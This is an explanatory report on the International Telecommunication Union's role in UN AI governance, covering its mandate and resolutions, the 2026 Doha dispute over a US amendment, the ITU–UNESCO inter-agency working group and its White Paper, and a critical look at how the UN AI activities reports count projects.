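# The International Telecommunication Union's role in United Nations AI governance

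## What is the ITU, and what authority does it have to work on AI?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies, with 194 member states and headquarters in Geneva. Its older work covers radio spectrum, satellite orbits and the technical standards that let countries' networks connect. Since 2017 it has also worked on artificial intelligence (AI). It runs the yearly AI for Good summit, develops technical standards and trains officials. With UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, it leads the working group in which UN bodies coordinate their AI work. It is also part of the joint secretariat for a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on AI governance, both of which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Its AI work gives it no power over governments or AI companies.

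### A UN agency that the UN does not run

The ITU was founded in 1865, eighty years before the UN, when governments needed to coordinate telegraph signals across borders, and it joined the UN system in 1949 (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). As a "specialised agency", it has its own founding treaty, member states and budget, and works with the rest of the UN by agreement.

The ITU's member states govern it through the Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. The ITU's *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026), a slide deck for delegates, describes the conference as the Union's highest policy-making body. The conference elects the ITU's leaders and adopts resolutions that set out what they should work on. Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states controls the money. Three sectors (radiocommunication, standardisation and development),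 each with an elected director, do the daily work. The standardisation and development sectors also hold their own large conferences, which adopt further resolutions.

The UN and the ITU each have their own Secretary-General. The UN's, António Guterres in 2026, heads the UN Secretariat in New York. The ITU's is Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American whom the member states re-elected in Doha in November 2026. Guterres did not appoint her and cannot give the ITU orders. The UN Charter lets the UN's Economic and Social Council coordinate the specialised agencies, but only by consulting them and making recommendations.

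The World Health Organization (WHO), the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and UNESCO are in the same position as the ITU, and AI affects all of their fields. The ITU runs one initiative on AI for health and another on AI for food systems, although the WHO already has a mandate for health and the FAO has one for food. Nobody at the top of the UN can settle such overlaps by assigning the subject to one agency, so the agencies have to coordinate voluntarily.

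They do so in the Chief Executives Board (CEB), where the heads of UN organisations meet, chaired by the UN Secretary-General. One of its committees, the High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP), handles policy. The CEB's annual report for 2025 (United Nations, 2026) gives a typical example of how the two work. In April 2025 the HLCP discussed demographic change. In July it set up a temporary task team of 18 UN entities, which mapped existing work and drafted common messages. The HLCP approved the messages and the CEB then endorsed them, which gave UN bodies a shared position to take with governments.

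These bodies can do little more than create and dissolve working groups, approve papers and agree on common positions. They have no authority over governments, and they cannot rewrite an agency's mandate or move its budget, because the agency's member states control both.

### From a summit to a mandate

The ITU began its work on AI by holding the first AI for Good summit in Geneva in June 2017, to look for uses of AI that would help with the UN's development goals. The summit has since become a year-round programme with webinars, competitions and training. In July 2026 the summit and the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on the information society, together drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026).

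The CEB and the HLCP also took up AI in 2017. The ITU led the preparation of the *United Nations System-wide Strategic Approach and Road Map*, a plan for capacity development in AI that the CEB endorsed in 2019. "Capacity development" is the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, infrastructure and workable policies, and the plan was aimed mainly at developing countries. This internal plan set out what UN organisations should do and placed no duties on states or companies. In 2020 the HLCP created the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, with the ITU and UNESCO as co-chairs.

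The ITU's member states did not adopt a Plenipotentiary resolution on AI until 2022, in Bucharest. By then, the ITU had been working on AI for five years and leading other agencies in that work for two. The resolution is narrower than this history would suggest.

In *Resolution 214* (2022), the ITU's member states resolved that the ITU should, "within its mandate and core competencies", continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and foster the networks and services on which AI depends. They also told the ITU's Secretary-General to focus on these aims, which amount to improving the networks that AI needs and using AI to improve networks, as when an operator uses machine learning to predict faults.

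In a looser instruction, the member states asked the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies "to realize the benefits of AI use cases for sustainable development", with AI for Good as an example. This work doesn't have to involve telecommunications, so an AI tool for crop disease would qualify. As far as Resolution 214 is concerned, this clause can cover most of the ITU's AI work outside its technical specialty.

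The resolution does not contain the words "governance", "regulation", "ethics" or "safety". It mentions standards only in a preamble paragraph about the work of other organisations, including UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

The standardisation sector filled that gap two years later, when its governing conference, the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA), met in New Delhi in October 2024 and adopted the ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024). The members instructed the sector's study groups, the expert committees that draft standards, to keep applying AI to telecommunications and to update older standards as the technology changes. They listed network operation, energy use, reliability and security among the topics. They also added the word "trustworthiness", which Resolution 214 does not use, and acknowledged the working group that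 the ITU leads with UNESCO. The title and nearly every instruction still tie the work to telecommunications.

The third text, Resolution 91, comes from the development sector, whose World Telecommunication Development Conference (WTDC) met in Baku in 2025. iAfrica reports that Egypt drafted and steered through an AI resolution there, probably this one given its subject and date. Under Resolution 91, the sector gives technical assistance and training, mainly to developing countries. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the Secretary-General sent to the Council in March 2026, lists work under the resolution that includes the use of AI to plan and price digital infrastructure, courses in the ITU's online academy, and a chatbot that answers questions using the ITU's own technical material.

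### Standards, training and meetings

That report to the Council is also the best guide to what the ITU does with these mandates. A 2025 review identified over 100 AI activities across the organisation. They fall into three main kinds, and all are voluntary for governments and companies.

Standards are the most technical part of the ITU's work on AI. The ITU counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, including drafts. Some concern telecommunications in the ordinary sense, such as methods for predicting the quality of a connection. Others show how broadly the term "ICTs" can be read, including a way to assess the environmental impact of AI systems, an image format based on machine learning, and work in progress on identity management for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The ITU publishes its standards as "Recommendations", which are voluntary unless a government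 writes them into law. Companies adopt them because their customers or suppliers use them.

Training is plausibly the most direct way the ITU affects national AI rules. In October 2025 the ITU launched a course on AI governance in Geneva, with participants from 33 countries, and it has since run the course in Asia-Pacific, Africa and the Americas. The course covers ethics, cybersecurity and legal frameworks. Participants also draft five-year AI governance plans, though their governments decide what to do with them.

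The ITU is best known for its meetings. AI for Good is the largest, but there are smaller exercises of the same type. On 16 November 2026, the ITU (2026) announced that it and the presidency of the COP31 climate conference had launched a voluntary pledge on AI's environmental footprint. Signatories promise measurable action in line with international standards.

Regulation requires a binding rule and a body that can apply it to those it binds. The ITU has both in one field, radio. The Radio Regulations are a treaty, and a board of 12 elected members interprets them and settles disputes over airwaves and satellite orbits, with billions of dollars at stake, according to Alexander. No such treaty exists for AI. The ITU cannot license a model, inspect a laboratory or fine a developer, and none of the three resolutions is a step towards letting it do so.

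Some of the ITU's AI work is hard to derive from a resolution about telecommunications, such as its course on AI governance and its place in the secretariat of a UN meeting on AI governance. In its report to the Council, the ITU says that its AI work rests on several resolutions, some from its own conferences and some from the UN General Assembly. The secretariat work, for instance, follows from a 2025 General Assembly resolution. This justification is reasonable, but the ITU's member states can still forbid the agency from taking on a task that the General Assembly has invited it to do.

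### The dispute in Doha

One member state apparently tried to do that in 2026. Resolution 214 was open for revision at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, Qatar, from 9 to 27 November, and there were six proposals to change it. Five came from the African Telecommunications Union, the European regional body CEPT, Australia, the Arab States, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. The consultant Anthony Rutkowski surveyed all six in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* a week before the conference opened, and considered these five modest.

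The United States submitted the sixth, which the ITU posted on 25 October as Addendum 10 to the country's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). According to a CircleID article, it would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the resolution, deleted references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. The writer wanted to keep the existing text, as his title shows, so his summary of the prohibition may be blunter than the proposal's wording.

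The new term came from President Trump, who told the General Assembly on 22 September that AI would from then on officially be "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that US documents were to adopt the name. In the same speech Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence", as Borenstein (2026) noted in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. The amendments in Addendum 10 appear to be based on Trump's speech.

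The United States has not published a fuller argument for the prohibition, but its other papers for the ITU are consistent with it. In the main document of its *Proposals for the work of the Conference*, it opposed any change to the ITU's treaty and preferred to alter policy by revising resolutions, as Addendum 10 would have done. In a submission on the ITU's next strategic plan, it asked for a text that would "focus on ITU's core mission and goals". The US and its allies have also resisted a larger ITU role in governing the Internet for years, and the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) presented the possible expansion of that role as a central question for the Doha conference.

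Resolution 214 itself supports a fair case for the US position. It tied the ITU's role to telecommunications and named other organisations that were already writing AI principles. The resolution grew out of two drafts, Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution* (2022) and one from European governments. On this view, the ITU has drifted from the role its members gave it, and a prohibition would return it to that role.

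A ban goes well beyond a narrow mandate. Resolution 214 does not address governance, which leaves the ITU free to help when the General Assembly or a member state asks. Read literally, a ban would have ended the governance course, which serves governments that want to write their own rules but lack the staff. It would also have put the ITU's secretariat work for the UN's new AI bodies in doubt. And it is unclear what would count as "supporting" ethics or regulation, since regulators might well rely on a technical standard for the security of AI agents.

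Other delegations stated their positions in general terms and did not publicly answer Addendum 10. The Council of the EU backed standards that respect human rights and are "in line with the ITU mandate". Mattsson's *One the road to Doha for PP 26* lists among Europe's aims that the ITU should embrace new technologies while taking account of its mandate and capacity. In Doha, the Holy See called for AI that serves the human person, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede defiende en la conferencia de la UIT en Doha* (2026). These positions are hard to reconcile with a ban on ethics work, though the European references to the ITU's mandate partly match Washington's concern that the ITU should keep to its field.

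The conference ended on 27 November. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 of the 194 member states took part and 158 signed the Final Acts, the legal record of the conference's decisions. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the agreed priorities. The AI priority covers the "secure and interoperable use" of AI, international standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient ICTs, and help for developing countries in building skills. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the outcome as an expansion of the ITU's AI work.

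The list uses "AI" where the United States wanted "super intelligence", which suggests that the renaming failed. The list is weaker evidence about what happened to the prohibition. Its AI priority doesn't mention governance, regulation or ethics, but neither did Resolution 214, so their absence is about as consistent with a defeat for the United States as with a compromise. The revised resolution would show what was agreed, but its wording is not public. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the closing day and restricted access to authorised users.

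## What has the working group led by the ITU and UNESCO done?

Whatever the revised Resolution 214 contains, it can instruct only the ITU, not the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Working Group). The HLCP created the group in October 2020 and oversaw it for five years. In that time the group produced two main texts: a set of ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, and a White Paper on AI governance. The HLCP ended the group's mandate in October 2025. The ITU and UNESCO have kept the group running since, though neither has named a body that now oversees it.

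### Why two agencies lead it

By 2020 the UN had two AI projects under way. The ITU was leading the 2019 plan for capacity development, and UNESCO was preparing a Recommendation on the ethics of AI, a non-binding text for governments. UNESCO's member states had requested the Recommendation in November 2019, and its Director-General appointed 24 experts to write a first version. According to the CEB's *Artificial intelligence*, a history of the board's work on the subject, UNESCO led other agencies in drafting a joint UN contribution to the text, which the HLCP approved in July 2020. Three months later the committee created a single group for both subjects, led jointly by the ITU and UNESCO. The CEB gives no explicit reason for the joint lead, but each agency already led one of the subjects, and a single leader would have had to take over the other's.

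The committee approved the group's terms of reference in March 2021. The CEB's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* lists four functions: exchanging information, strengthening the UN's internal capacity, adding to agencies' existing work, and cooperating to build governments' capacity. None lets the group set policy for an agency, and only the last concerns anyone outside the UN. The members are all UN bodies. According to the ITU, they numbered over 40 in 2024 and over 60 by March 2026.

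Members drafted the group's texts and consulted the rest of the UN system. The texts then went to the HLCP for approval and the CEB for endorsement, as usual. This process could be quick. For example, the HLCP approved the ethical principles in July 2022 and the CEB endorsed them in September.

### Principles for the UN's own use of AI

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which is addressed to governments, in November 2021. The AI Working Group then adapted it into rules of conduct for UN organisations. The CEB's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* sets out these ten rules, which apply from a system's design to the end of its use. Under these rules, an organisation uses AI only for a defined purpose, and only where AI is necessary and proportionate. It avoids doing harm, keeps its systems safe and secure, treats people fairly and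 considers sustainability. It also protects privacy and data, preserves human oversight, makes its systems transparent, takes responsibility for them, and includes the people they affect.

If a UN agency wanted software to flag doubtful applications for aid, the principles would require it to explain why it needs AI for this job, check whether the software disadvantages particular groups, and keep a person in charge of the decisions. The CEB could not stop the project if the agency skipped these steps, because the principles "guide" UN organisations and the CEB has no inspectors or penalties to enforce them. The principles bind staff only when an agency writes them into its internal rules. A company that sells AI to the UN would be bound by them only through the terms of its contract.

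In 2024, the AI Working Group recommended that UN bodies "put in place or update internal policies" on AI, so many agencies apparently still had rules to write two years later. By then, a different group had taken up that work. The HLCP and its sister committee for administration, the High-level Committee on Management (HLCM), had decided at a joint meeting in October 2023 to set up an HLCM task force on the UN's use of AI. The task force has since produced a framework for a model policy, which is also a non-binding template. In its report on how UN bodies use AI, the CEB (2024) warned that agencies were building AI tools separately and risked duplicating effort.

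### The White Paper

The same joint meeting asked the AI Working Group to review existing UN laws, standards and institutions that might apply to AI, partly to inform the Advisory Body on AI, which the UN Secretary-General was forming that month. The group surveyed 44 UN entities, interviewed ten of them and read the literature. The HLCP discussed a draft in March 2024 and approved the final text on 16 April, after a further consultation.

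In the CEB's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024), the group lists over 50 instruments that the entities named. Some deal with AI itself, and others with related subjects such as data, cybersecurity and copyright. The list also includes general international law, such as human rights treaties, which applies to conduct involving AI as it does to other conduct. It also covers arrangements for other global problems from which AI governance might learn.

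A few of the non-binding texts had already influenced national policy. UNESCO was testing a method for assessing countries' readiness for AI, starting with a group of 50. Scotland had incorporated guidance on AI and children from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, into its national AI strategy. INTERPOL and 15 law enforcement agencies had tested a toolkit on responsible AI from the UN's crime research institute.

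The total of 50 is much less informative, because agencies put forward their own instruments and a treaty counts for as much as a toolkit. The group stated that it had not judged the quality of the instruments, analysed them legally or compared them with instruments from outside the UN. The survey therefore shows that many UN bodies have instruments relevant to AI, but its method could not determine whether these instruments together provide adequate governance.

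The White Paper compares institutions across five jobs: building scientific consensus, setting norms, regulating and monitoring, helping countries to develop, and coordinating across the UN. Its treatment of regulation is the most contentious part, because some experts were then calling for new international bodies to govern AI. The group looked at how existing bodies oversee civil aviation, shipping and nuclear energy. It found lessons in their audits and monitoring, but cautioned that AI is "decentralized" in a way that these fields are not. Anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them, which makes models harder to track than the fuel at a known nuclear site.

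This is a good objection to inspecting every AI system, but a weaker one to inspecting only the most powerful. The group also points out in the White Paper that a few companies and countries control the design and manufacture of the chips, and that most of the firms that profit from AI are in a handful of countries. Inspectors could start with those companies and countries.

The group concluded that no single institutional model would suit every purpose. It favoured a "networked approach", in which existing agencies handle AI in their own fields and coordinate with one another, partly because new treaties and institutions take a long time to negotiate while the technology moves fast. That is true, but existing agencies wrote the White Paper, and they would have the most to lose from a new one. The paper is therefore better evidence of what UN bodies can offer than of whether the world needs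 another. It did support one kind of body that the UN lacked for AI, one that provides independent scientific assessments, because it found that these help governments agree on what to do.

There are fifteen recommendations. Six general ones ask, among other things, that AI governance rest on international law, build on current UN work and connect with the governance of data. The other nine are for the UN system:

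- combine the UN's instruments on AI into one toolbox for governments
- classify existing instruments, so that people can find which ones apply to a problem
- adopt internal policies on the use of AI
- share good practice through online observatories
- use existing expert networks to build consensus and report technical developments
- hire and train in-house AI experts
- set up "sandboxes", supervised trials in which countries can develop common methods of risk assessment
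- build foresight into all work on technology
- invest in skills, data and computing power to narrow the gap between countries

As summarised in the White Paper, none of the nine recommendations has a deadline or names an agency that must carry it out. Most would also require money or staff, which the AI Working Group could not assign.

### Twelve more months

The HLCP asked the group for a plan to follow up the White Paper, and debated it in Madrid on 7 and 8 October 2024. Two weeks earlier, UN member states had adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that also proposed a new UN office to coordinate this work. Because the office's role was not yet known, Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, and Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO presented the plan as a transitional one, lasting 12 months. It included more joint training, the toolbox, better classification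 of instruments, and contact with outsiders through AI for Good and UNESCO's own forum on AI ethics.

According to the CEB's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024), members praised the group and agreed to the 12 months, but did not accept the plan as it stood. They wanted a small number of activities that the group could finish within the year, and an explanation of how these would fit with the Compact. They also suggested that the group leave operational work, and work that involved governments directly, to forums with a mandate for it. The committee's chair, Inger Andersen of the UN Environment Programme, concluded that the group should concentrate on "policy coherence, rather than operational matters", and asked the co-chairs to revise the proposal.

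These instructions were hard to satisfy together. Members called for "concrete and practical outputs" and gave priority to capacity building, but training a ministry's staff is operational work that involves a government. Several members who wanted the list shortened also proposed additions, such as ethical guidelines for humanitarian work and a closer look at data for AI. The safe work for the group was mapping, classifying and publishing. The HLCP approved a narrower plan in March 2025, and the main product was the UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable database of UN projects.

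As co-chairs, the ITU and UNESCO led the group and promised "dedicated resources", but they could decide little on their own. They still needed the other agencies' consent for a one-year work plan.

### What changed in October 2025

In April 2025, Andersen told the group's members that it would not continue under the HLCP after the committee's October session. She was following guidance from Guterres, as chair of the CEB. She cited the established practice that the HLCP's subsidiary groups are temporary and exist for coordination inside the UN. In Madrid, the committee had closed two other groups, on data governance and on future generations, once they had finished their work.

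Meanwhile, governments had begun to rely on the group. In August 2025 the General Assembly asked Guterres to draw on it to support the Assembly's new scientific panel and governance dialogue. That made the group more useful, but a worse fit for a committee concerned with internal coordination.

The HLCP met in Vienna on 2 and 3 October 2025. Lamanauskas and UNESCO's Max Kendrick presented the final report and proposed that the group become a standalone mechanism outside the committee. The CEB's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025) records "strong support" for this. In its formal decision, the committee thanked the group, took note of its report and concluded its mandate "under the Committee's remit", but did not create the new mechanism or approve terms of reference for it. The co-chairs committed to working out those terms with the members afterwards.

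That December, the ITU told its member states that the group had "transitioned into a stable institutional coordination mechanism", with the ITU and UNESCO as its joint secretariat. This is compatible with the HLCP's account, but it leaves out that the committee had ended the group's mandate. Someone who read only the ITU's version might think that the HLCP had promoted the group. The CEB dates the group 2020–2025, while the ITU treats it as the same group in its sixth year. In substance, the two lead agencies carried on with the other members' goodwill after the HLCP ended its mandate.

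Before October 2025 the group reported to the HLCP. The committee's report, the United Nations overview of the CEB's work in 2025, and the ITU's publications about the group since then do not name a new body for it to report to. The ITU informs its Council, which oversees the ITU but has no authority over the group's other members. The HLCP seems to have turned to other topics, since AI is not among those in the summary of its next meeting in the CEB's *Report of 51st Session* (2026).

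The group has no published budget of its own. The ITU and UNESCO provide the secretariat, so they presumably bear most of the cost. They promised to do so in Madrid, where they also invited other agencies to contribute. In March 2026 the ITU's Secretary-General asked the Council for additional funds for AI activities in general, without specifying a share for the group.

The new arrangement is "stable" in that nobody has announced an end date, and the group no longer has to ask the HLCP for another year. But the group has lost its route to endorsement, by which a new set of principles would have gone to the HLCP and then to the heads of all the agencies. Unless the new terms of reference provide another route, a text from the group now has only the authority that individual members choose to give it.

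### A second group with some of the same leaders

While the HLCP was winding up the AI Working Group, the ITU was also co-chairing a newer one, the Working Group on Digital Technologies, which coordinates how UN bodies carry out the Global Digital Compact. The other co-chair is the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the part of the UN Secretariat that coordinates digital policy. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 7*, an online progress tracker, shows that the UN established the group by its deadline of 31 December 2024. The tracker also sets out plans for monthly meetings between agencies and quarterly reviews by senior officials.

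The group has over 35 UN entities as members, according to UNCTAD's *The Global Digital Compact*, a set of slides on the Compact's first year. The slides also mention a system for tracking milestones and terms of reference that expire in 2027. On paper, this group has a clearer assignment than the AI Working Group and a set date for deciding whether it should continue.

It has five subgroups, and the ITU, ODET and UNESCO lead the one on AI. The subgroup follows up on the Compact's provisions on AI, while the AI Working Group can address AI in any part of the UN's work. In practice the two are hard to separate, and by December 2025 they were holding regular joint meetings.

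Joint meetings make sense because a small agency may have one official who covers AI, and that person would otherwise sit through the same discussion twice. The AI Working Group has more members, so agencies outside the Compact's working group can also give their views. The meetings also help ODET draw on the agencies, which have most of the technical expertise, as it works for the Secretariat, which has to support the processes that the General Assembly creates.

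The drawback is that if the two groups jointly prepare a UN position on AI, it is unclear which of them should answer for it, and only one has a published reporting system. Governments have also shown some impatience with duplication across the UN's AI work. In a 2025 review of the CEB's activities, one delegation complained of a "concerning redundancy" among the UN's 700 or more AI initiatives and asked for clear metrics and no extra spending (United Nations, 2025). Two groups that share members, subjects and leaders are open to the same complaint. Merging them would be tidier, and 2027 would be a natural time to do it because UN member states are also due to review the Compact that year.

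### New tasks from the General Assembly

On 17 December 2025, two months after the HLCP ended the AI Working Group's mandate, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/173 without a vote. The resolution reviews twenty years of follow-up to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005. The *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) calls on the group to map the UN's capacity-building work on AI and identify gaps. It also asks the group to address those gaps through measures including research programmes and a fellowship for government officials, with a focus on developing countries, and to report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2026.

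The request goes further than the HLCP had allowed. A fellowship for officials is operational and involves governments, and in Madrid members had wanted the group to leave that kind of activity to others. *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, by CADE, a civil-society alliance on digital policy, reports that some governments supported the tasks as a way to build skills, while others feared that they would duplicate existing work. Under the paragraph, the group receives no new money and must use the UN's existing capacities.

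The group's public response is a web page that the ITU hosts on the UN AI Resource Hub. The page does at least part of the mapping. It lists a fellowship for women diplomats who work on disarmament, UNESCO training for judges, a UN Women school for young leaders in Asia and the Pacific, and many other programmes. Nearly all belong to individual agencies, and some are older than the resolution, such as a project that began in 2023 and trained Mongolian police to investigate human trafficking. The page contains no analysis of gaps, such as which countries or professions the programmes fail to reach.

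The closest match to the requested fellowship is a fellowship on AI for the public sector, which pays public employees' course fees. It may well fund places on a course with nearly the same name that the ITU and UNESCO teach together. For research, the page lists a coalition on AI and inequality under the UN's social development institute. The coalition's members have not yet settled their specific commitments.

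The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* mentions calls for more skills and computing power in developing countries, but it does not mention a report from the AI Working Group. The account is brief, so the group may still have reported.

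## What do the UN AI activities reports count, and what can they show?

Members of the AI Working Group also supply the entries for the Activities Report, the ITU's compilation of AI projects across the UN system. The latest edition covers 2024 and lists 729 projects from 53 UN entities, compared with 406 projects from 47 entities a year earlier. The rise may well be a sign that the UN is taking up AI quickly, as the ITU says, but the total depends on what each agency decides to submit, and agencies submit very different things. The report is useful for finding out who in the UN works on a subject, but it is a poor measure of how much AI work the UN does and contains little information on whether that work succeeds.

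### How the ITU compiles a report

*United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2023* (ITU, 2024) describes how the ITU compiled it. Entities that had contributed to earlier editions revised their chapters, and seven new entities wrote theirs from scratch. Another seven sent no update, so the ITU reprinted their chapters from the year before. It counted all 47 entities as having "participated", although only 40 had sent anything for that edition. The ITU then put the submissions into a common format and extracted statistics, such as how many projects had partners and how many had finished.

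The published method is mostly editing and has no step for checking whether a project exists or works as described. The ITU states that it took reasonable precautions to verify the information, but this looks like standard legal wording, and the ITU offers no warranty.

The method also does not define a project. The ITU describes the report as a directory of "AI-related projects, initiatives, events and processes", which leaves agencies to decide what counts as one project. An agency that builds a chatbot, trains staff to use it and writes guidelines for it could enter one project or three.

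In the 2023 edition, the ITU cautioned that the report was "not intended to produce an exhaustive inventory". That description fits the report's method better than the one the ITU was giving its Council by March 2026, when it called the report the UN system's "only comprehensive directory of its kind on AI".

### What an entry looks like

A typical entry has a description, a status, start and end years, a subject area, related development goals, partners and a contact person. UNESCO's chapter in the ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* shows how much the entries vary.

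One entry is about governance in the strict sense. UNESCO is working with the European Union and the Dutch Digital Infrastructure Authority on how public authorities should supervise AI. It plans to report on how supervision works in the EU and elsewhere, produce case studies for the authorities, and then consult widely on recommendations for how to supervise AI. The project could affect how regulators treat companies, but the entry describes UNESCO's plans and has no information on whether any regulator has changed its practice.

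Another entry, a handbook for training journalists to report on AI, does include some results. UNESCO says the handbook helped raise awareness and use of AI among 300 journalists in Tanzania, and that an adapted version was used to train journalists from 49 African countries. It lists the project as "ongoing" with an end year of 2023. Both can be true, since people keep using a handbook long after it is finished, but it means a project can stay in the count after its end date.

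A third project in the chapter is a framework for culture and arts education, which a UNESCO conference adopted in Abu Dhabi in February 2024. According to its entry in the ITU compilation, it qualifies because it "includes two specific references to AI". It counts the same as the work on supervision in the total of 729.

Many entries are about AI but do not use it, such as UNESCO's network of women experts on AI ethics, which has no planned end date. It is therefore misleading to describe the total as a number of uses of AI, as the ITU did when it wrote in its *AI for Good* impact report that AI "is being used in nearly 400 projects" across the UN.

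### Which goals the projects serve

The ITU also sorts the projects by Sustainable Development Goal. UN member states set these 17 goals for 2030, and they range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. According to a summary by UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department, 84% of the projects in the 2024 edition were linked to specific goals, most of them to more than one. The five most common goals were decent work and economic growth; industry, innovation and infrastructure; reduced inequalities; peace, justice and strong institutions; and partnerships.

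The agencies choose these labels themselves, and adding one takes little effort. UNESCO gave the same eight goals, including health and climate action, to its project on AI supervision and to a project that helps African and small island states with AI policy. It seems to have applied one list to several projects on AI ethics, so the 84% is weak evidence that the projects advance the goals.

The bottom of the ranking is more informative, because few agencies claimed to be working on clean water, clean energy, responsible consumption, or life in the sea and on land, even though the labels are so easy to add. The ITU had found the same five gaps in the editions for 2022 and 2023. A UN body looking for areas with few AI projects could reasonably start with these five.

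The share of projects with partners fell from almost 60% in the 2023 edition to nearly 45% in 2024, although their number rose. Perhaps more of the newer projects are internal tools, such as chatbots for staff, or perhaps more agencies left the partner field blank.

### The series since 2018

The ITU has compiled the report since 2018. The early editions were modest. For *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2019), 36 agencies wrote two-page reports. The agencies discussed the collection at a meeting in New York that September, then agreed to share it with CEB members and make it public.

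| Year in the edition's title | Projects | UN entities | Projects per entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 150 | 36 | about 4 |
| 2020 | about 260 | 36 | about 7 |
| 2021 | 226 | 40 | 5.7 |
| 2022 | 281 | 40 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 406 | 47 | 8.6 |
| 2024 | 729 | 53 | 13.8 |

The total for 2019 is an estimate. The ITU's *UN activities on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that the edition after 2019's had about 260 projects, an increase of almost 75%. The figure of 226 comes from the UN Innovation Network's *UN Activities on Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page that appears to describe the 2021 edition. The 2023 edition has 408 projects, but the ITU has since used 406 without explaining the difference.

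The two latest editions also came out the year after the one in their titles. The ITU accepted material for the "2023" edition until 30 April 2024 and released it at that year's AI for Good summit. It published the "2024" edition at the next summit, on 10 July 2025, as it records in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). ITU documents sometimes confuse the title year with the publication year. In December 2025 the ITU correctly gave 729 projects for 2024 and 406 for 2023, but three months later it told the Council that the report had 729 projects "in 2025", up from 406 "in 2024". Someone who combined the two documents might conclude that the total did not change between 2024 and 2025.

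An edition covering 2025 does not seem to have appeared. In late June 2026, the ITU's page for the series, *UN Activities on AI Report*, still listed the 2024 edition as the newest. The ITU could have released another at the summit in July, as in the two previous years, but there is no sign that it did.

### What the growth means

Between the last two editions, the number of projects rose by about 80% and the number of entities by about 13%. Most of the growth came from each entity listing more projects, on average 13.8 instead of 8.6, a rise of 59%.

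Six entities contributed to the report for the first time in the 2024 edition, including the World Trade Organization and the UN's staff college. According to the contents list, their chapters fill about 17 of the 500 pages, so entities that were already in the report must have supplied nearly all of the 323 additional projects.

Some of these projects are surely new. Generative AI spread quickly in 2023 and 2024, and a small team can build a chatbot in weeks. But fuller reporting would produce the same figures. Suppose an agency had the same 20 AI projects in both years. In the first year, the official responsible for the report knew of eight. In the second, a successor wrote to every department and found 14. The agency's count would rise by 75%.

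The ITU has partly acknowledged this problem. In the 2023 edition, it attributed some of the fluctuations in its analysis to changes in staff and in the level of reporting. But in the next sentence, it treated the rise in the number of projects as proof of a growing emphasis on AI. That rise should be read with the same caution, since it may also reflect changes in staff and reporting.

Earlier editions suggest that the totals depend a good deal on how projects are reported. From 2020 to 2021, the number of projects fell by about an eighth, while the number of entities rose from 36 to 40. The UN is unlikely to have cut its AI work that year, so the drop probably reflects a change in what the ITU or the agencies counted as a project.

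The reports also keep old entries, so their totals reflect what agencies have done over several years more than what they are doing now. The ITU described 84 of the 281 projects in the 2022 edition as new, which means about 197 had probably appeared in earlier editions. In the 2023 edition, 22% of the projects with a known status were complete.

Start years would allow a better test. If most projects added in 2024 also began that year, that would be good evidence of new activity, while many earlier start years would indicate late reporting. The test would be incomplete because some entries, such as the journalism handbook, have no start year.

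Even a perfect count of new projects would not show how large they are. The entries in UNESCO's chapter have no budget field, so a programme costing millions and a single workshop would look alike. The World Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) together fill about a fifth of the 2024 edition, which may reflect large programmes or just thorough reporting.

Duplicated work raises the total, because two agencies that build nearly the same translation tool add two projects to the report. The CEB warned in 2024 that agencies risked duplicating each other's work, and the ITU repeated the warning in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, right after presenting the 729 projects as evidence of momentum. Participants in the ITU's governance meeting at the 2025 summit wanted the UN to set up a system-wide reporting framework by 2026 that would hold institutions to common standards, modelled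 on the frameworks for climate commitments. The Activities Report could supply a list of projects for such a framework, but it contains no common standards.

The ITU made a more useful inventory in the 2025 review of its own AI work. It assessed the activities by strategic priority, risk, funding, resources needed and potential to grow, and considered which to expand, maintain or end. Other agencies might be reluctant to publish such judgements about themselves. Adding only funding and resources to the UN reports would be easier, and would still make the yearly totals much more meaningful.

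### From a report to a database

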